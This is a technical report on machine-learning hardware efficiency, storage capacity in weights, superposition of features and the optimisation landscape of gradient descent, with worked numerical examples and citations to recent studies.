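intensity = 2Bd² / (2d² + 4Bd) = Bd / (d + 2B).

When B is much smaller than d, this is close to B, because the weights account for nearly all the bytes and each weight is used once per token.

The chip has a corresponding ratio, its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's 2026 specification for its Rubin GPU gives 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 19.2 × 10¹² bytes a second, or about 208 operations per byte. A calculation with a lower intensity leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data. With d = 8,192, the ceilings are:

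| Tokens (B) | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 15.9 | 8% |
| 128 | 124 | 60% |
| 256 | 241 | 100% |
| 16,384 | 3,277 | 100% |

Loading this matrix takes about 7 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.03. Up to about 200 tokens, adding another takes almost no extra time. Training easily exceeds that number of tokens. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens spread over 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. The calculation is the same whether or not the tokens come from the same text.

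The threshold depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, the Rubin GPU is more than four times as fast and each weight takes half as many bytes, so the chip needs about 456 tokens to stay busy.

The gain also depends on sharing one matrix among all the tokens. If every token had its own matrix, the chip would load d² new weights for each, and the intensity would stay near 1 however large the batch. A large batch therefore helps to test one hypothesis on many examples, but not to test many unrelated sets of weights on one example each. (EGGROLL's thin matrices get round this for evolution strategies.)

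### What large training runs achieve

Real training runs fall well short of their hardware's peak speed. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, which divides the operations the model needs by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the pretraining of a language model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Utilisation was 21% in steady running but averaged 18%, because the run had 103 recoveries and the chips took about half an hour after a restart to regain most of their speed. Of the run's 21.9 days, 77% went into steps that counted towards the final model. (Other uses of the cluster took up 1.7 days.) The computation that contributed to the final model was therefore about 14% (18% × 77%) of what the chips could theoretically have done.

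Part of the shortfall arises because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. It has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any one token. This saves much arithmetic but splits each batch among the experts. In DeepSeek-V3, another such model, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives one token in 32 on average. Giving each expert 208 tokens therefore takes a batch of about 6,700. The chips also have to send tokens to one another, because they hold different experts.

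Some of this waste is avoidable. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BaGuaLu-2*, report 35% utilisation for a mixture-of-experts model with 1,040 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs. They found that the load on the experts was fairly even in 97.1% of updates, but in the rest the imbalance reached up to 2.6 times, enough to overflow a GPU's memory and stop the run. In a test with an existing system on 512 GPUs, reserving enough memory for these spikes reduced utilisation from 30.0% to 24.6%. Their own system adjusts its memory use during the run.

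Small models on a few chips have fewer of these problems. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48–52% for models with 560 million to 3.2 billion weights on four H100 GPUs. Even Beam's 14% is far above the half a per cent possible with one token at a time.

### Programs on a GPU

A GPU runs its threads, the parallel copies of a program, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. LSU's lecture notes, *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 6*, explain that this saves hardware and energy because the chip fetches each instruction once for all 32 threads. When a branch splits the threads between two paths, the chip runs one path while the remaining threads wait, then runs the other. In the worst case, the warp runs 32 times slower.

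The power-of-two program from the Number Game has this problem. It halves a number until the result is odd, so 32 takes five halvings and 31 takes none. A warp testing the numbers from 1 to 32 goes through five rounds of halving, with 32 slots in each round, but uses only 31 of the 160 slots. The eighteen-weight network performs the same few sums for every number, so no slots go unused.

Such a program also doesn't use the chip's matrix units. Without them, the Rubin GPU can do at most 130 × 10¹² 32-bit arithmetic operations a second, about a thirtieth of its 16-bit matrix speed.

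Programs without branches suit parallel hardware much better. *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (Haut, Basin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds physics formulas to fit data. It uses genetic programming, which improves a population of programs by random mutation and selection. The system gives each formula its own block of threads, and each thread evaluates the formula on a different data point, so the threads in a block rarely diverge. A modest server could test a million formulas on 512 points each in under half a second.

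Running different programs side by side is harder, because they vary in size and shape while a GPU works best on regular blocks of numbers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Population-Level Parallelism in Tree-Based Genetic Programming for GPU Acceleration*, store every program in an array of the same length. Their system ran up to 304 times as fast as earlier GPU versions but only up to 18 times as fast as the best CPU library, which suggests that the earlier GPU versions were often slower than good CPU code. It peaked at just over 10¹¹ program operations a second, about a ten-thousandth of an H100's peak for matrix arithmetic, although a single program operation can be as complex as computing a sine.

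### Text and human judgement

Text suits parallel hardware better than programs do, because a neural network interprets it. If one language model scores 100 hypotheses on 50 examples each, all 5,000 combinations pass through the same weights in large batches. This uses the chip as fully as training does, though each score takes many more operations than a small network would need.

Writing a new hypothesis is slower than reading one, because a language model has to write tokens one at a time but can read them together. To write a single text, a model with 7 billion two-byte weights on a Rubin GPU has to load all 14 billion bytes for every token. Each load takes at least 0.73 milliseconds, so writing a 300-token revision takes about 0.22 seconds, while reading 300 tokens takes about a millisecond. Writing 200 revisions at once would take only slightly longer than writing one, but all 200 would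 start from the same results. A revision that responds to the previous one's score has to wait until the model has written and tested the previous one.

Haut and colleagues faced the same trade-off when searching for formulas. Each search had 15 minutes, enough for a few generations of a huge population or many generations of a small one. The best size depended on the problem. Populations of 10 million solved the most problems overall, but populations of 1,000 also did well. Only populations of 5 or 10 million consistently found one of the formulas. Extra parallel hardware allows more candidates per generation, but it can't make up for having too few generations on problems that need many.

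Gradient descent also has to finish each update before starting the next, and an update can be slow. I calculate from Zhai and colleagues' figures that each one took about 18 seconds in their 512-GPU test. But in that time the chips processed a large batch of examples in parallel and combined the results into one change to all the weights. A language model revising a text can process just as large a batch, but it has to condense the results into a few sentences, which it generates one token at a time.

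People are slower still. Suppose a labeller in imitative generalisation takes a minute to decide which of two guidebook entries is more plausible. In that minute, a Rubin GPU working at 21% of its peak could put about 3.6 million tokens through the 7-billion-weight model. This difference in speed is a good practical reason for Barnes's procedure to use networks that imitate the labellers, since the networks can judge candidates in large batches. The search still needs fresh human judgements throughout. Hiring more labellers would allow more judgements per round, but each round would take at least as long as one judgement.

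### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had backpropagation and the main components of image-recognition networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to matrix multiplication. GPUs, which eventually made deep networks practical, were designed for graphics and video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

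Programs and explicit rules once had this hardware advantage. Several specialised AI machines of the 1980s, including those of Japan's fifth-generation computer project, were suited to Prolog and LISP, languages that handle logical expressions well. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the available tools easily.

Chips and networks have since adapted to each other. According to *Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026), all the major chip architectures now have units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. The paper rewrites part of a physics simulation as matrix products to use these units. Network designers also adapt to the available hardware and software. The Beam team had been using 256 numbers for each attention head, a part of the network that compares tokens. After finding a fault in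 the GPU code for that size, they switched to 128, which more software supported, and saw no loss of quality. Ideas that can't adapt so easily are at a greater disadvantage. Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Hooker admits that it is hard to establish how much of the advantage of weights comes from this history, because nobody can rerun it with different chips. The LISP machines show that suitable hardware does not guarantee success, but they are a poor test of the ideas because general-purpose processors were improving so quickly that specialised machines were rarely worth the money. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence which chips companies build, so a promising method need not depend on luck. However, when Hooker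 was writing, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, which is a lot to spend on a method that hasn't yet worked at scale.

### What physics favours

Dense matrix arithmetic would have an advantage even without this history, because moving a number takes much more energy than calculating with it. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) cites an estimate by the engineer Mark Horowitz that fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as computing on the processor. For a model with 7 billion two-byte weights stored in laptop or phone memory, the paper calculates that fetching the weights takes 2.24 joules per token. By Horowitz's ratio, the arithmetic would take roughly 0.002 to 0.02 joules. If 200 tokens share one fetch, each token's share falls to 0.011 joules, about the same as the arithmetic.

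Matrix multiplication reuses its inputs unusually often. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes about 2d³ operations on 2d² inputs, so each number takes part in d multiplications. Some chips build this reuse into their wiring. *A Cross-Domain Matrix Engine for Signal Processing and Deep Neural Net Inference* (2026) describes one such design, the systolic array, in which a grid of simple units passes numbers along its rows and columns. Each unit multiplies the pair of numbers that reaches it and adds the product to a running total. A number fetched once is used across a whole row or column, and the wires between neighbouring units are short. A program that jumps unpredictably between instructions and data offers much less reuse on any chip.

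Physics does not require all the energy that computing with weights now uses, though. *Exstill* (2026) puts arithmetic at a fraction of a per cent of the energy per token on a GPU serving a small model. It attributes much of the rest to the GPU's general-purpose design, which involves, for example, padding calculations to fit the hardware's fixed shapes and fetching every weight again for each token. The chip it proposes keeps the weights beside the arithmetic units. This would reduce the energy needed to use weights, but a designer could also build a specialised chip for some other kind of hypothesis.

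### Networks of logic gates

Logic gate networks are a test of that possibility. A logic gate takes two bits and returns one, and there are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR. Once trained, the network is a circuit of these gates, with no multiplication and no weights to fetch from memory.

In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues built a logic gate network that recognises handwritten digits with 97.3% accuracy. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire, it takes 24 nanoseconds per digit. They estimate that on a modern custom chip it would use 4.4 picojoules, less than the 20 picojoules needed to fetch a single bit in the memory calculation above. A larger circuit of 147,000 gates, listed in *LILogic Net* (2025), reaches 98.5% accuracy and processes 250 million images a second. On this task, a discrete model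 can run with very little time and energy on hardware that suits it.

Logic gate networks are still far behind ordinary networks on harder tasks. Park and colleagues' version scored 13.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, up from 10.6% for the standard design. Ordinary networks usually improve as they get wider, but logic gate networks soon stop improving. When Park and colleagues widened the first layer of the standard design from 128 to 512 small circuits, the average difference between circuits fell from 3.05 to 1.86 on their scale, so many of the added circuits were near copies. Their remedy, sending each image through only some of the circuits, helped with width but not with depth. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) had proposed a new way of parametrising the gates to make deep networks trainable, but when Park and colleagues tested it, accuracy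 levelled off or fell slightly as they added layers. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) is more hopeful about tasks with many classes, but Park and colleagues say that reaching the scale of large language models remains a challenge.

The finished circuits don't use weights, but gradient descent needs weights to find them. During training, each gate in the basic method is a weighted mixture of all 16 types, and its inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. AND becomes the product ab, for example, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which agree with the real gates when a and b are 0 or 1. Backpropagation can then adjust each gate's 16 weights on an ordinary GPU. At the end of training, each gate becomes the type with the largest weight. Park and colleagues trained all their networks this way on a single GPU.

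## How much knowledge fits in weights, and how is it packed?

Weights are quick to train, and they also store knowledge compactly. Researchers measure this compactness in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their measurements rely on the fact that anyone who can predict data well can also compress it well.

### Prediction as compression

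Suppose that a message consists of As and Bs, and that a predictor gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2 at every position. (These are the figures in an example from *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024).) A simple code spends one binary digit on each letter, so AAABA takes five digits. Arithmetic coding turns the whole message into a single interval instead:

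1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. A gets the lower 80% of it and B the upper 20%.
2. Let each letter narrow the interval to its own share. AAA leaves 0 to 0.512, B narrows this to 0.4096 to 0.512, and the last A leaves 0.4096 to 0.49152.
3. Send the shortest binary fraction that lies inside the final interval. Here it is 0.0111, or 0.4375 in decimal.

A receiver who has the same predictor and knows that the message has five letters can repeat the narrowing and recover AAABA from the four bits 0111. The width of the final interval is the product of the letters' probabilities, 0.08192, and a narrower interval takes more bits to locate. A letter with probability p adds −log₂ p bits, which is 0.32 for each A and 2.32 for the B, for a total of 3.61, which rounds up to four.

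Training a language model usually minimises the same sum, so any reduction in the loss shortens the compressed text in proportion. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as training a compressor. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own software that was not in the models' training data, the average loss per token was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, about 0.76 for a recent model. The recent model could compress the same files into about 23% fewer bits.

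The receiver also needs the predictor. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) notes that language models compress text far better than standard tools like gzip. But such comparisons usually leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla, one of the models compared, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The compressed messages can be short because the weights already contain much information about text.

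This gives a way to measure what a model has stored. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) count a text as memorised to the extent that it takes fewer bits to encode with the model than without it. They subtract the bits that a good general model of such text would also save, so correctly answering a sum doesn't count as memorisation.

### Why facts share weights

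A network spreads each fact across many weights, whereas a database keeps each fact in its own place. For example, a layer might turn a list of 1,000 numbers for a country into another 1,000 for its capital. The simplest way to store "France, Paris" is to add to each of the layer's million weights the product of one of France's numbers and one of Paris's. Storing "Japan, Tokyo" and other pairs adds their products to the same weights, so each weight ends up as a sum of small contributions from many facts.

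If the lists for different countries are at right angles, the patterns don't interfere, but a layer 1,000 wide has room for only 1,000 such lists. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) cites a better arrangement, in which the lists are random and overlap slightly. The number of facts can then come close to the number of weights.

Facts that have something in common can also share weights. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest network that could memorise a given set of facts. Some sets were random. In others the relations were symmetric, as with siblings, so half the facts followed from the other half. Symmetric sets of 360 or more facts fit in narrower networks than random ones, but only when the researchers tuned the training thoroughly. When they tuned only the learning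 rate and batch size, both kinds of set needed the same width.

It is hard to say which part of a network holds its facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews experiments that trace recall mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. But when Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed these layers in *Physics of Language Models*, the remaining attention layers, which compare tokens, stored just as much per weight after enough training. With a tenth of that training, removing the feed-forward layers cut the amount stored per weight by a factor of more than 1.5, so feed-forward layers may simply learn facts faster.

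### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text mentions a dog. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a small case that also occurs in trained toy networks.

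Suppose two neurons have to record three features: whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a dog, and whether it is about chess. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120° from the other two: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess. The network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum and the feature's direction, then uses a ReLU to replace a negative result with 0. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 before the ReLU.

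| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for French, dog, chess | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same record as a text with none of them.

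These failures matter little if the features are rare. Suppose each is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more are then active in only about 3 texts in 10,000, and the squared error, summed over the three features, averages about 0.00015. A network that gave French and dogs a neuron each and left out chess would have an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If p is the probability that a feature is active, the errors are 1.5p² + 1.5p³ with sharing and p without it, so sharing is better as long as p is below about 0.46. Without the ReLU, the error from sharing at 1% would be about 0.015, and leaving out chess would give a smaller error.

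Overlap is also worthwhile in larger networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that for many independent, equally common and rarely active features, the best arrangement always has some overlap. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) argues that when some features matter more than others, the important ones get more selective neurons and the rest continue to share neurons.

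Overlaps can be much smaller in wide layers. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is only 0.016 when m is 4,096, and the number of directions that fit with only slight overlap grows exponentially with m. But the interference from active features adds up. With 40 active at once, the reading for an inactive feature would typically be off by about 0.1. The number of features active at once can therefore limit a layer long before the total number of features does.

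### Superposition and scaling

Overlap may help explain why larger language models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to compress many features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them, adjusting the training rule to control how many features each network kept. When a network kept only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the features it dropped occurred. The loss of networks that kept nearly all the features was proportional to 1/m, where m is the width of the layer, across a wide range of feature frequencies. This is expected from the geometry, because the average squared overlap between features is also about 1/m.

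"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" also analysed four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights, treating each token as a feature. In the last layer, which produces the scores for the next token, the squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, so doubling the width removed about 47% of it.

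The close match does not establish the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap measurements cover only the last layer, while the loss depends on the whole network. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other layers' share of the loss shrinks at a similar rate, but did not test this. They also expect the pattern to weaken above 70 billion weights, where developers have mostly made models deeper instead of wider.

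### Computing with overlapping features

Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, which takes many more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of logical problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can represent exponentially many. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features, or one for every ten weights in a 1,000-by-1,000 layer. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. Their limit applies to a network design that must be able to handle every problem in the class, so a particular problem may need fewer neurons.

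Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that shows how such sharing can work. For every pair of features, the network computes whether both are active, which means 499,500 answers for 1,000 features. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. To get the answer for one pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons that take input from both features. Other active features sometimes make the same neurons fire, but these errors largely average out if few features are active. With enough features, the design needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs, but the number of features required can be very large because the theory allows for large logarithmic factors.

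It is less clear that training finds arrangements like this. One toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's advantage to an unintended effect of the architecture, which mixed the inputs into the target answers. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes only 50 of the functions.

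*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then removed the accident and replaced the squared error with its fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. The trained network handled all 100 functions about equally well, although its outputs were somewhat too small. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve functions. When the researchers transferred one function's activity pattern to another function's neurons, the largest output moved with it in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that one small network computes in superposition. For larger networks, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that having fewer neurons than features does not by itself show that a layer does so.

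### Bits per weight

To measure how much fits in practice, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. With 67,200 possible birth dates, a date takes 16 bits to specify, and all six facts take 47.6 bits. They trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million weights on these biographies and used the loss on names and facts to calculate how many bits each model must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight regardless of depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

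Morris and colleagues measured how much models can store by training them on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount stored rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling, which averaged 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight for models with 16-bit weights. Switching to 32-bit weights doubled the memory each model took up but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

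Several newer studies measured capacity in other ways. Basareh and colleagues required models to recall up to 49,920 random facts perfectly, and showed them each fact as many as 40,000 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the rest of a model stays fixed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained networks to memorise random labels, and *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a measure like Morris's to descriptions of invented people.

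| Study | What the network stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, recalled perfectly | 2.04–2.19 for the larger sets |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | At least 2.00 in the best case |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |
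| *Linger and Lose* | Descriptions of invented people | 2.5–3.3 |

The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only selected facts about each person, while Morris's measure includes everything the model learned about the particular examples. The figures also depend on training, and most are lower bounds because a longer or better-tuned run might have stored more.

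The number of bits stored per weight also depends on which weights are counted. Basareh and colleagues' largest set of facts contained about 700,000 bits. The network had only 4,617 weights outside the table that gives each name its own list of numbers. To hold all the facts, those weights would each have to store about 152 bits, but a 32-bit number can store at most 32. The table, which made up 99% of the weights, must therefore have held most of the information.

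Storage depends on all the weights in a model, including those it doesn't use for a given token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which use only 8.8% of their weights at a time, and found that capacity per weight fell by a factor of just 1.3.

### Thirty-eight years of reading

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Good compression reduces English to about one bit per character, so this is equivalent to about 28.8 billion characters of text. At six characters per word, including the space, that is about 4.8 billion words, slightly more than the 4.5 billion in English Wikipedia in early 2024. Someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need 38 years to read that much. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, the equivalent text would take 21 years to read.

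Weights are not an especially efficient way to store text, though. With 16-bit weights, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, while a compressed file of the same text would take up only 3.6. But people can't read a compressed file directly either, and the readable text would take up 28.8 gigabytes at one byte per character. A reader would still have to find the relevant passage in it.

Ordinary prose may record facts even less compactly than this comparison implies. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words in total, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, the 16 billion bits of facts that fit in 8 billion weights would take more than 23 billion words to write out. This is a rough guess, since they did not measure the knowledge in real books.

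If z in imitative generalisation has to be about as large as the weights, as Christiano concluded, then by these figures a prose z to match an 8-billion-weight model would fill 48,000 books of 100,000 words each. No labeller could judge it as a whole, so people would have to judge it in pieces.

### Capacity and usable knowledge

A useful z might be much shorter, because capacity is only an upper limit on how much knowledge a model stores. For example, a network filled to capacity with random strings contains no useful knowledge.

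Real training data far exceeds what the weights can hold. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it has about one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens, so it can't have memorised most of its data. When they trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their weights were full. With more data, the models memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a full network can reduce its loss further only by storing patterns that many passages share. Its implicit prior then partly determines which patterns it stores.

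A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on a single fixed wording of each biography. These models stored nearly 2 bits per weight, but the researchers' earlier experiments had shown that models trained this way can answer almost no questions about what they memorised. Training on varied wordings let models answer questions about the facts and did not reduce capacity.

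Junk text in the training data also reduces a model's capacity for useful facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. When a special marker was put in front of the useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2.

A compressed model can also lose knowledge but stay fluent. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits did almost no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models compressed this much still write rare words that they can no longer define. In *Linger and Lose*, low precision destroyed facts about individual people but left standard sentence patterns intact. Shared patterns probably survive better because training reinforces them far more often than it does any single fact.

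### What sharing does to a single neuron

The sharing that saves space is also a main reason people can't interpret individual weights and neurons. In the three-feature example, a value of 0.5 in the first neuron could mean that the text is partly in French, or that it is in French and mentions a dog. To tell these apart, a reader needs the second neuron's value and the directions of all three features. A large network has thousands of neurons in each layer, and nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers have to estimate them from the network's activity, using methods such as the dictionary learning in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

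More space would not necessarily give each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that don't overlap, each with its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, although this saves no space. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found similar sharing in a network trained to report whether pairs of features were both active. The network spread its answers over many neurons even when it had enough for every pair to have its own.

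Sharing also makes weights hard to edit, because changing the weights that hold one fact can affect the other facts stored there. A person can, by contrast, delete a sentence from a guidebook without changing the rest.

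## Why does step-by-step descent find good weights?

A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so gradient descent could stop at the first poor local minimum it reaches or stall where the loss is nearly flat. In practice it usually finds good weights, and researchers have offered only partial explanations for this.

### A hard threshold and a soft one

Suppose the correct rule is "x is above 0.5", and a learner has to find the threshold 0.5 from four examples. The values 0.2 and 0.4 have the label 0, while 0.6 and 0.8 have the label 1. The hypothesis has one parameter, t, and outputs 1 if x is above t and 0 otherwise. When t is 0.7, the hypothesis misclassifies only the example 0.6, so the loss (mean squared error) is 0.25. Moving t to 0.69 or 0.65 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss jumps when t passes an example and is flat everywhere else, so its slope can't be used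 to decide which way to move t.

A soft threshold replaces the jump with a steep but continuous rise. The output becomes 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − t))), which is close to 0 well below t, exactly one half at t, and close to 1 well above it. At t = 0.7 the loss is 0.152 and its slope is 0.97, so lowering t by 0.01 should reduce the loss by about 0.0097, and the actual reduction is 0.0096. If each step moves t downhill by a tenth of the slope, t goes from 0.7 to 0.603, then 0.539, 0.513 and 0.504.

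The same rule can be written as the program "x > 0.5". Replacing > with < reverses every answer, deleting the decimal point leaves a line that Python rejects, and replacing 5 with 6 gives a rule that is nearly right. The program's text doesn't show which edit will help, so a search has to run each edited version to find out. In a neural network, a small enough change to a weight always has a small effect, which the gradient predicts.

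A smooth loss can still be too flat for descent to make progress. If t starts at 5, the soft threshold outputs almost exactly 0 for all four examples. The slope is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so t would hardly move in any practical number of steps. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 1,000 makes the threshold nearly hard, so the loss at t = 0.7 is effectively flat again.

### Saddles and bad minima

Training can stall at any stationary point, a setting of the weights where every slope is zero. At a local minimum, the loss does not fall in any direction, although a much better minimum may exist elsewhere. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so there is still a way down. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points out that for losses that are not bowl-shaped, classical theory guarantees only that descent approaches a stationary point. Finding the lowest point of such a loss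 can be intractable even when the problem looks simple.

One common argument is that bad local minima are rare because networks have so many weights. Suppose that at a typical stationary point each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. With 20 directions, all of them curve upwards at only about one point in a million, and a large network has billions of directions. Real directions are not independent, so physicists have adapted their models of disordered magnets to make the argument more careful. In these models, stationary points with a high loss tend to have many downward directions, and the minima have a low loss. Huang and Deng (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that nobody has verified the models' assumptions for practical networks.

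Mathematicians have proved a firmer result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs or other non-linear operations. With squared error, every local minimum in such a network is global. The result does not extend to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

Ordinary networks do have bad local minima. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks learning to imitate another network of the same type, and found families of bad minima that training can settle into. Adding neurons made the best solutions easier to reach, and training ended in bad minima less often. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) also cites evidence of poor local minima in some problems of practical interest.

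Descent can also take a very long time to leave a saddle. One example is a chain of weights whose product should be 1. With two weights, a and b, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, but the loss curves downwards from there if both weights grow together. Starting with both weights at 0.01 and using a step size of 0.1, descent needs about 40 steps to bring them to 0.5. A chain of three weights needs about 1,000 steps and a chain of four about 50,000, because the slope for each weight has the product of all the others as a factor, and that product is tiny when they are all small. In these longer chains the saddle has no downward curvature, so it is degenerate, and the known guarantees of fast escape do not cover it.

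Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the absence of bad minima doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will learn quickly. They studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication at each branch of a tree and can represent simple logical formulas. They gave a computer-checked proof that if such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum of minimum norm (roughly, one whose weights are no larger than necessary) is global. Yet gradient descent can't learn some of these targets in a reasonable number of steps. Since the guarantee covers easy and hard targets alike, it can't explain why descent succeeds on the easy ones. The researchers suspect that degenerate saddles cause the difficulty. For one hard target, they proved that the saddle at the half-learned solution becomes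 flatter as the number of inputs grows.

### Very wide networks

If a network's output were a linear function of its weights, the squared error would be a simple bowl and descent would reach the bottom. Extremely wide networks come close to this. So many weights contribute to each output that each has to move only slightly to correct an error, and for such small changes the output is almost linear in the weights.

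*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) analyses training with the tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry measures how much a step that changes the output on one example also changes the output on another. In a network of width m, the curvature of the output shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so the tangent kernel of a very wide network stays almost constant near the starting weights. Training then behaves almost as it would in a linear model.

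The required widths are far larger than those used in practice. *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the least demanding proofs need a width that grows roughly as the number of examples to the power 1.5. For the 60,000 handwritten digits in the standard MNIST training set, this gives a layer of about 15 million neurons and a network with billions of weights. The digit classifier in the evolution strategies experiment described earlier had 60,000 weights.

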